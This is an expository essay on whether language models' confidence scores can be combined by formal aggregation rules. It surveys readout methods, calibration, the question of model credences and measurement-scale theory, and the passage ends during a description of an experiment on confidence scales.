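# Whether confidence scores from language models can be combined by formal rules

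## How language models give confidence scores and how formal rules combine them

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Software generates text by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the input and running the network again. A confidence score is a number, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, that developers obtain from a model and attach to a claim or an answer. An aggregation rule is a formula that turns several scores into one score or one decision. The usual rules are averages, weighted votes and Bayesian updating, which statisticians studied long before language models existed. Each rule relies on assumptions about the scores it combines.

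Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gives an example in which the task is to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. For one case, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read nine paragraphs of facts and scored each for how strongly it leaned towards a violation. From lowest to highest, the scores were 0.56, 0.58, 0.70 (twice), 0.81, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.97 (twice). Their mean is 0.791, but Bayesian updating, starting from the share of violations in the training data (0.898), combines them into 0.121. The Court had found a violation, and the model's own single estimate for the whole case was 0.70. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but a score of 0.70 means something different in each formula.

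Other systems also require a choice of formula. The fact-checking system in *TRUST Agents* (2026) obtains a label and a confidence score for each retrieved passage, then merges the labels and scores into one verdict. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) splits a claim into sub-claims, uses a model to estimate the probability of each, and multiplies the estimates.

### Four readouts

A readout is a method of getting a confidence score from a model. The simplest readout is to ask the model for a verbalized score, which is a number it writes out as text. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the prompt repeats the question, shows the model its full earlier response and requests a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). A program then extracts the number and divides it by 100. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and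 Di Eugenio, 2026) averages the number over three repetitions, because a model can write a different number each time.

A token-probability score uses the probabilities that the model computes before it writes anything. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied this readout to yes/no questions with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in September 2026. They took the 100 most probable next tokens, added up the probabilities of those that read "yes", ignoring spaces and capitalization, did the same for "no", and divided the "yes" total by the sum of the two. For example, if the model gives "Yes" 0.50, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.25, "no" 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.10, the score is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. The score leaves out the remaining 0.10, but this remainder is worth recording because a large one means that the model was likely to write something other than a plain answer. For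 Qwen3.8-27B, the "yes" and "no" tokens typically held about 97% of the probability. When the question offered two alternatives ("is the label either X or Y?"), these tokens held less than 80% in three readouts out of ten.

In a variant of this readout, the model checks its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, have a model answer a question, then show it the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the first option. Here too, the calculation affects the score. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide P(True) by the sum of P(True) and P(False), whereas *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses P(True) without this division. If the options receive probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20,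 the first method gives 0.75 and the second 0.60.

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that have the same meaning. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a model that is asked who directed *Fight Club* and answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, for a score of 0.95. Longer answers have to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers per question, had a language model group them and left out refusals. The score also depends on the number of samples and the sampling temperature, even when the evidence stays the same. Ten samples can only give multiples of 0.1, and a lower temperature, which makes the software favour the most likely tokens more strongly, generally raises agreement.

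Measurements suggest that these four readouts do not capture the same quantity. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small models of the older Qwen2.5 family and found almost no rank correlation (0.086) between verbalized scores and sampling agreement. The readouts also diverge in Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model. When Li and colleagues asked it about a statement and its negation, the first-token readout favoured "no" for both in 196 of 480 pairs. The verbalized readout did so in 10 pairs and more often favoured "yes" for both.

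Studies disagree about the best way to get a confidence score from a language model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three studies with different findings: Tian and colleagues (2023) found verbalized scores better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among sampled answers better than verbalized scores. The ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

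### What the numbers are probabilities of

The first-token score is literally the probability that the model's next token is a form of "yes", given that it is a form of either "yes" or "no". P(True) is the probability that the model picks the option "True" when it sees the proposed answer. Sampling agreement estimates the probability that one more answer, drawn at the same settings, would have the same meaning. These are all probabilities of events in the model's output, and none of them is by definition the probability that the claim is true. A verbalized score is a different sort of thing. It is a piece of text whose content is a probability, and the model might write "70" with a token probability of 0.4. (Whether any of these numbers expresses a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, is a separate matter.)

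Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to explain why a model's output probabilities can differ from the probabilities of events in the world. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text the way people write it will produce "heads" as often as people write "heads" in such a sentence, and people do not report events in proportion to their frequency. Earlier language models, for example, tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model trained to give correct answers should predict heads every time, with probability 1, because that maximizes its accuracy. A model should produce 0.6 only if its task is to report the chance of heads. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model for it explicitly, though they grant that the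 numbers models write in response are often poorly calibrated.

Wagner and Abend's argument is about what training rewards, and actual models can behave better than it suggests. Kadavath and colleagues tested a 52-billion-parameter model, their largest, that had been trained only to predict text. Its token probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Versions trained further on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, as Wagner and Abend would expect, but rescaling the probabilities with a single constant largely fixed this. So the probability a model gives to an output can serve as an estimate of a probability in the world, if someone has checked that the two match for that model, type of question and method of reading out the probability.

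The wording of a prompt can also change the probabilities a model gives to particular phrases. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) considers a model that gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt is reworded without changing its information, these become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the combined probability of the urgent meaning stays at 0.60. This is the probability that the model's output expresses urgency. Dixon's method treats it as an estimate of the patient's condition only after calibrating it against cases with a known reference probability.

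### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

Researchers judge confidence scores by several standards, including calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that 70% of claims scored 0.7 are true. Discrimination is how well scores separate correct from incorrect answers. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

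A set of scores can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and vice versa. Matta and colleagues point out that a model which is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A model that gives 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.50 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. The data of Ghosh and colleagues come close to the first case. They had the Qwen2.5 models choose among labels from "certain" to "no idea", converted the labels to numbers and compared these verbalized scores with sampling agreement on the same 842 questions. The verbalized scores had a smaller average gap between score and accuracy, 0.037 against 0.070. But they mostly stayed near the models' overall success rate of 28%, and sampling agreement did about twice as well at sorting the questions into more and less reliable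 groups.

Scores on logically related claims are coherent if they all fit a single probability distribution. In an example from Li and colleagues, a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to it lacking support. No distribution allows this, because the two must sum to 1. Coherence can be checked without knowing the right answers, by asking several related questions about the same case. Measuring calibration and discrimination requires cases with known answers, and the results hold for that collection of cases.

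### The main aggregation rules

Take two scores, 0.7 and 0.9, for the same claim. The arithmetic mean of n scores is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

here 0.8. A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight first, with the weights summing to 1. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when such formulas return the correct probability. The mean does so when the scores describe alternative cases of which only one applies. If a question about "Cambridge" may refer to the English or the American city with equal chance, and the claim has probability 0.3 for one and 0.8 for the other, the overall probability is 0.55.

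A confidence-weighted vote chooses among different answers. For each answer it adds up the scores of all the responses that gave it:

total(a) = sum of pᵢ over all responses i with answer a,

and the answer with the largest total wins. If one response says A with a score of 0.8 and two say B with 0.35 each, A wins by 0.8 to 0.7, although B has more votes.

Bayesian updating treats the scores as evidence. It works with odds, p/(1−p), so that a probability of 0.9 becomes odds of 9. The rule is

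posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio₁ × likelihood ratio₂ × …

The prior odds are the odds of the claim before any evidence is considered. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In logarithmic form, the same rule adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios to the prior log-odds. Language models rarely give likelihood ratios directly, so a system has to derive them. If b is the prior probability of the claim and p is its probability after one piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio is the odds of p divided by the odds of b. With a prior of 0.5, scores of 0.7 and 0.9 have likelihood ratios of 2.33 and 9, which give posterior odds of 21, or a probability of 0.95. With a prior of 0.9, the same scores give a probability of 0.70, because the score of 0.9 equals the prior and adds no information, while the score of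 0.7 is below the prior and counts as evidence against the claim.

This happened in Saka's example. With a prior of 0.898, the formula treated every paragraph that scored below 0.898 as evidence that there had been no violation. That would be right if Claude Opus 4.8 had started from a 90% chance of a violation and lowered it after reading the paragraph. But its instructions were instead to give a score that leaned towards violation and used the whole range from 0 to 1.

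Dempster's rule comes from a theory of evidence in which a source can leave part of its weight uncommitted. The rule multiplies the weights of independent sources, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Other formulas combine scores for different claims. If two independent sub-claims have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the probability that both hold is 0.63, and the probability that at least one holds is 0.97.

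Ordinary testing can fail to show a difference between rules. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two scores, the mean and the Bayesian formula with a prior of 0.5 always fall on the same side of 1/2, and that both exceed it exactly when the scores sum to more than 1. The two rules therefore get the same result on a test that only counts correct yes/no decisions at a threshold of 1/2, even though two scores of 0.8 give 0.80 by the mean and 0.94 by the Bayesian formula. A system that calls in a human reviewer below 0.9 would do so for the first value but not the second.

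### What the rules require of the scores

An aggregate can be read as the quantity its formula is meant to compute only if the inputs meet the conditions of that formula. There are five:

1. The scores lie on the scale the rule needs. Picking the highest score takes only a correct order. A mean also needs the step from 0.5 to 0.6 to amount to as much as the step from 0.8 to 0.9.
2. They do not depend on irrelevant wording. Otherwise the aggregate changes when someone rephrases the question.
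3. They cohere. Odds use 1−p as the probability that the claim is false. In the example with 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation, the first score gives odds of 2.33 in favour, and the second gives odds of 0.67, which are against.
4. They are the kind of quantity the rule combines, such as a probability under one of several alternative readings, a probability after seeing one piece of evidence, or a likelihood ratio.
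5. Their dependence is known. Two passages copied from one news report are not two pieces of evidence, and treating them as independent is double counting.

Different rules need different items from this list. The mean over alternative readings of a question needs the probability of each reading. It does not need independent sources, because its formula holds however the readings are related. A weighted vote that only has to choose an answer does not need calibrated probabilities, but it does need a fixed zero point. Adding 0.15 to every score in the vote above, for example, makes B win by 1.00 to 0.95. Multiplying the scores of sub-claims needs no prior, but either the sub-claims must be independent or each score must assume that the earlier ones hold. Bayesian updating in the form given here is the most demanding, because it needs all five conditions and a known prior.

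A combined score that fails a condition may still be useful for ranking answers, even if it cannot be treated as a probability. Elahi and colleagues combined the scores of pairs of models that had debated a question. Their formula adds log-odds as if the two models' evidence were independent, which it is not after a debate, and the combined scores were too high. They still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than a single model's scores did, across 30 pairs of open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

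## Whether a score reports a degree of belief

Researchers often describe a confidence score as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, which attributes a credence to the model. The word "credence" has two main senses. In the mentalist sense, a credence is a psychological state that guides action together with desires. If someone thinks rain is 70% likely and dislikes getting wet, their credence helps cause them to take an umbrella. In the behaviourist sense, common in economics, a credence is a construct that an observer infers from choices. If a person will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, the observer assigns them a credence of 0.7, assuming that every cent is worth the same to them. The statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that if someone's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, exactly one set of probabilities represents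 them as maximizing expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

A model's confidence score would report a credence in the mentalist sense if it depended on an internal state that also guides the model's behaviour. To report one in the behaviourist sense, the score would have to match the probabilities that best explain the model's choices. Neither sense requires the credence to be accurate, since a person can have a credence of 0.9 in something false.

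### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street ask what scientists mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether current techniques can measure them.

Keeling and Street argue that when scientists attribute degrees of confidence to language models, they mean it literally. The attributions look like descriptions of fact, and scientists support them with measurements, which suggests that they think there is something to measure. Keeling and Street say the attributions cannot be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because they cover claims about films or history as well as claims about which word comes next. They also reject the reading that the attributions are shorthand for numbers that developers extract from a model and tune until they are useful. Many of the researchers say they want honest models, which report their own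 confidence accurately, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if imitating confidence differs from having it. The argument is about what researchers generally intend, and Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, such as the designer of a voting system, who may want only the useful number.

Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences in the mentalist sense, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside what models write about their own confidence, because training on human text could produce such reports whether or not models have credences. A better argument is that credences would explain what models can do. A model can find its way around a simulated environment through text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has internal degrees of confidence about where things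 are, but learned patterns in language might also explain this. Further evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations, which can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that the activations would allow the same predictions if they encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like representation of true and false need not come in degrees.

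Keeling and Street argue that the usual techniques for measuring credences may miss them even if models have them. A verbalized score is a random draw from the numbers the model might have written, so a single score is unreliable. Repeating the question helps. If most of 100 reports lie between 93 and 97, a credence of about 0.95 is a reasonable guess, and human reports probably vary in a similar way. But the spread of repeated answers depends on settings that the user chooses. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at a temperature of 2. Some software also discards unlikely tokens before drawing. If it keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to pass a combined probability of 0.5, the first answer appears every time. Keeling and Street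 suggest using a temperature of 1 and discarding no tokens, which reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. Even then, they find no mechanism that would make this distribution reflect the model's credence.

Inferring a model's credence in a proposition from its token probabilities requires a "bridge principle", and Keeling and Street reject the obvious candidates. Using only the probability of "Yes" leaves out synonyms such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding the synonyms still leaves some probability on irrelevant words. Dividing by the combined total for yes and no, as Li and colleagues did, removes the irrelevant words but also ignores "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the claim. It is unclear how to merge a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into one credence. Equivalent wordings of the question can also produce different probabilities.

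These objections are reasons not to equate a score with a degree of belief. A score could still carry information about one, and experiments can test whether it does.

### The assumption behind sampling agreement

Matta and colleagues use the term "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that the share of sampled answers with a given meaning equals the model's credence that this answer is correct. Studies that use sampling agreement usually make this assumption without stating it, but nothing guarantees that it holds, because the variation among samples comes from the software's random draws.

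A model that answers sensibly can violate the assumption that sampling agreement matches credence. As with Wagner and Abend's coin, a model trained only to be correct should always give the likelier answer, so its sampling agreement would be 1 even if its credence in that answer were 0.6. A model trained to repeat a stock answer would also score 1, even if it had no information on the matter.

How well variation in a model's output indicates its uncertainty seems to depend on the model and its training. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version of it trained further on human preferences. The AUROC of sampling agreement fell from 0.591 to 0.498, about chance, while its calibration error improved slightly. The test used only 200 questions and the starting value was already low, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning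 model, sampling agreement reached an AUROC of 0.825, higher than that of either verbalized or token-probability scores.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

If models have credences in the mentalist sense, their confidence should affect what they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects decisions to abstain from answering. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase, the model had to choose an option, and they recorded the token probability of its choice, calibrated on other questions. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, abstaining, and a prompt that urged caution.

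GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its first-phase score predicted abstention with an effect about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty, its subject matter or the availability of relevant sources. At a score of about 0.77, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain, and a score 0.1 higher made abstaining about 12 percentage points less likely. But the score alone reached only 0.106 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 for no help to 1 for perfect prediction.

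To test for a causal effect, the experimenters took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in how confidence led to a decision.

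Part of this result follows from the definitions. The confidence measure included the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable. An intervention that lowers the option's probability is therefore bound to reduce abstention. The second phase is better evidence for a credence-like state, because the scores came from a task in which Gemma could not abstain.

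In a final phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), verbalized scores also predicted abstention, and did so better than they predicted correctness. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, without advance notice, it saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on two sets of questions. When the models chose from ten labelled levels of confidence, the AUROC of their ratings was higher for the later decision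 than for correctness, by a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.018. Kumaran then removed the part of the verbalized scores that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to useless for predicting correctness.

A verbalized score can report fairly accurately how ready a model is to stand by an answer and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. If credence is understood in behaviourist terms, the score's link with the model's later choices is a reason to call it a report of credence. But that link doesn't help an aggregation rule that needs the probability that a claim is true.

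### Whether choices match stated probabilities

Bets reveal more about a degree of belief than a single decision to abstain, because the odds can vary. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) collected seven models' scores on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then told the models to bet up to $100 at the site's odds. If a model scores an event at 0.7 and the site's odds imply 0.4, the model should bet that the event will happen. No model's bets matched its scores in this way more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models often made most of their bets against their scores.

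Most of the models could handle the task itself. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market price for heads was 0.25 or 0.75, all seven except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side. The market price is not a good explanation either. A model might reasonably move its estimate towards the price, but an estimate that moves from 0.7 towards a price of 0.4 still favours the same bet. Pal and colleagues suggest that the readouts miss the confidence that models act on, or that models have no fixed confidence at all. The bets were fairly stable, since their directions correlated at about 90% between two different instructions about how to value money. This stability fits the first explanation somewhat better, at least for betting.

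Credences should also combine with the stakes to guide decisions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer, a penalty of λ points for a wrong one and nothing for abstaining. The expected score for answering with confidence c is c − (1 − c)λ, so answering is worthwhile only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose to 100, and their verbalized scores barely changed. This is compatible with GPT-4o's caution in the abstention experiment, because the tasks differed. GPT-4o was prompted to be cautious and the experimenters inferred a threshold afterwards, whereas the models in this study had to work out a new threshold from the penalty.

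Tests with bets and penalties assume that a model pursues the goal in its prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops two tests that don't need this assumption. The first checks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. For example, if a model gives a group of patients the same 0.3 probability of illness, but the ones it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions use information that is missing from the stated probability. The second checks whether decisions shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises.

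Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnosis tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test. The failures were largest for Llama 4 Scout. Adding its decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average, compared with 5% to 6% for the others. Decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly failed to do so in one. Passing both tests would mean only that a roughly rational agent with those credences could have made the same decisions, and would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

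*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the results that most favour attributing credences to language models. Smolin and Wilder obtained 16 outputs from each of nine models on up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some outputs were probability estimates and others were decisions, including the same choice in three equivalent forms. For example, a model should act when the probability exceeds one third if the prompt states that threshold, penalises a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, or offers a bet that wins two points or loses one.

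Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden number for each case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the remaining outputs correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. In the best models, one written probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. GPT-5.6 Terra also applied thresholds close to those in its instructions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B applied different thresholds to equivalent prompts, and weaker models often required a higher probability before betting. The hidden numbers for these models put cases in a meaningful order, but the models did not use them consistently as probabilities.

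This is evidence for credences in the behaviourist sense. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of it and still deny that models believe anything. They also found that a credence may belong to a single run. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 assessed the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which reasoning text they had generated first. Averaging ten such runs is more like averaging the opinions of ten people who have read the same file than averaging ten readings from one instrument.

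A model can represent information without acting on it, so looking inside the model does not settle whether a score reports a degree of belief either. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b collect a key and open a door in a small grid drawn as text. Before the model reasoned, probes could read from its activations with perfect accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Yet the moves it made without reasoning were worth 0.467 less on average than the best move for the decoded state, on a scale of values inferred from its behaviour. Reasoning reduced this shortfall to 0.268. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after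 it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves.

### Whether a useful number needs a belief behind it

An instrumentalist can accept all these doubts and reply that they do not matter. Forecasters can average thermometer readings even though thermometers have no beliefs, and an aggregation rule may likewise need only numbers that track the truth. Keeling and Street describe the view that if the aim is to get calibrated estimates, it makes no difference whether those estimates reflect credences. They reject it as an account of what scientists generally mean, but that does not rule out using scores this way.

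Wang and colleagues provide some support for the reply. They used a simple program, instead of the models, to decide when to abstain by comparing each verbalized score with λ/(1 + λ). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the program did better than the models' own decisions for all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash's result, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.517 to −0.169. The scores therefore contained information that the models' own decisions had not used. However, all ten results were below zero, which is what a program that always abstained would have got, so the scores were too high to serve as probabilities on those questions.

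The instrumentalist can meet two of the five conditions for combining scores by checking them against known outcomes. These conditions are that the scores lie on the right scale and that they are the right kind of quantity. Suppose a model wrote "90" for 40% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. A "90" then has a likelihood ratio of 4, whether or not it reports a degree of belief, and Bayesian updating can use that ratio. If half of the claims were true, then 80% of those scored "90" were true, so a rule that needs a probability should use 0.80. These figures hold only for that model, readout and kind of claim. The physics of expanding liquids gives a reason to trust a thermometer on new days. Keeling and Street object that no known mechanism gives a comparable reason to trust language models' scores.

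The reply does not establish the other three conditions. Unlike a thermometer's reading, a language model's score for a claim may change with the wording of the question, even when both wordings have good records. Good average records also do not guarantee that the scores for a claim and its negation sum to 1. Showing that models have credences would not guarantee this either, since people's credences can be incoherent too. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with one another. Dependence is a problem even for thermometers. Two in the same patch of sunlight will both read too high, and their separate records do not show how often they are wrong together. The same is true of two prompts to one model, or two models that learned from the same text.

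## What the distance between two scores means

The first condition for combining scores is that they lie on the scale the aggregation rule needs. Averaging temperatures makes sense because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Confidence scores are not guaranteed to have equal steps. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a participant who gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. A single point separates right from wrong, and the rest of the scale is unused. Averaging would treat that point as negligible, while multiplying odds would treat it as the difference between odds of 99 to 1 and certainty.

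### Four kinds of scale

Measurement theory classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. The best-known classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946).

An ordinal scale fixes only an order. The hardness scale for minerals ranks them by which one scratches which, and any other increasing series of numbers would work. An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences, but its unit and zero are conventions. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a true zero, so only the unit can change. An absolute scale permits no change. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives the example of counting the people in a room. A probability is also on an absolute scale, because doubling 0.4 does not express the same chance in another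 unit.

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted rescaling. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. "Today is 10% hotter" is therefore true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, so it isn't meaningful in this sense. A comparison of two temperature differences has the same truth value in both units.

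### Three votes and two winners

The same test applies to a confidence-weighted vote. Suppose answer A has one vote with a score of 0.9 and answer B has two votes with scores of 0.5 each. The table shows the totals for the original scores and for two rescalings that keep their order. In the last row, the scores are 90 and 50 on a scale from 40 to 100, and (c − 40)/60 converts them to the range from 0 to 1.

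| Version of the scores | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| Squared | 0.81 | 0.50 | A |
| (c − 40)/60 | 0.83 | 0.33 | A |

Squaring changes the relative size of the steps between scores. The formula in the last row changes only the zero and the unit, so the steps stay in proportion, but it also changes the winner because the answers have different numbers of votes. Lowering every score by the same amount reduces A's total by that amount and B's total by twice that amount.

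Suppes and Zinnes discuss a statement of the same form about temperatures, that the highest temperatures of two days add up to more than the highest temperature of a third day. The statement is false if the first two days reach −5 °C and 15 °C and the third reaches 12 °C. It is true when the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 23, 59 and 53.6 °F.

A weighted vote needs a fixed zero point, which should mean "no support", but it is not obvious where that point lies. On a yes/no question, a score of 0.5 is the right confidence for a coin toss. The vote above still counts it as half a vote, whereas a rule that adds log-odds would give it no weight, and A would win. The order of the scores does not determine whether one 0.9 is worth more than two 0.5s.

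### The scale each rule needs

| Scale | Permitted rescaling | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Maximum, minimum, median |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Comparing means |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Weighted vote |
| Absolute | None | Multiplying odds |

The maximum needs only an ordinal scale, because the highest score stays highest under any rescaling that keeps the order. The median of an odd number of scores also needs only an ordinal scale. The median of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.7, and the median of their squares, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.81, is 0.49, the square of 0.7. With an even number of scores, the median is usually the average of the middle two, which assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. Taking the lower of the two avoids this assumption.

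Few rules for combining scores give equivalent results under every rescaling that keeps the scores in order. If such a rule must also treat all scores alike and never give a lower result when a score rises, it can only pick out the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the middle or the second highest (Marichal, 2009, *Aggregation functions for decision making*). A rule that may treat sources differently can also combine minimums and maximums. These combinations are the main rules in the survey *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009). For example, a system could take the higher of two models' scores and cap it at the score of a third model that checks the claim.

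Comparing means requires an interval scale. Suppose one answer has scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and another has two scores of 0.65. The second has the higher mean, 0.65 to 0.60. After squaring the scores, the first has the higher mean, 0.45 to 0.42. Changing only the unit and the zero could not reverse the order, because it changes both means in the same way. Marichal also proves that only the minimum, the maximum and the arithmetic mean suit an interval scale if a rule must meet three conditions. The rule must treat all scores alike, its result must never fall when a score rises, and it must give the same result for a square table of scores whether it combines the rows first or the columns first.

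Multiplying odds requires an absolute scale, since even a change of unit can reverse the conclusion. With a prior of 0.5, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give combined odds of 1.5, in favour of the claim. Multiply both scores by 0.9 and the odds become 0.96, slightly against it. However, if the prior is 0.5 and the only question is whether the combined probability exceeds 1/2, multiplying every log-odds value by the same positive constant does not change the answer. Changing the temperature rescales the log-odds of token probabilities in this way when there are only two possible answers, so the decision does not depend on the temperature, although the combined probability does.

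Stevens did not want to ban calculations that break these rules. He noted that psychologists often averaged ordinal data and got useful results, and that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. We would need experiments to find out how unequal the steps are.

### Where the scores cluster

Asking a model for a probability does not guarantee that its answer is on an absolute scale. Suppes and Zinnes point out that the scale type of a set of numbers depends partly on what the numbers represent. Shoppers can trust the pointer on a butcher's scale because someone has checked it against known weights. Suppes and Zinnes complain that behavioural scientists often use instruments whose readings nobody has checked in this way. A verbalized score is also an unchecked reading until someone compares it with outcomes.

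Another check is to change the endpoints of the scale. If a model had a fixed degree of confidence and simply converted it to the scale named in the prompt, an answer it scored 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 would get 94 on a scale from 40 to 100, since both are 90% of the way up. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, compared scales in this way with six main models. They used 1,000 four-option knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

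Each model was prompted for an answer and then for a whole number between two endpoints, where the lower meant "no confidence at all" and the upper "absolute certainty". Five scales started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Three more ended at 100 and started at 20, 40 or 60. The last five had irregular endpoints: 0–73, 14–86, 7–79, 3–38 and 0–97. Dai and Wang converted all scores to the range from 0 to 1, using the formula (c − 40)/60 for the 40–100 scale and the equivalent formula for each other scale.

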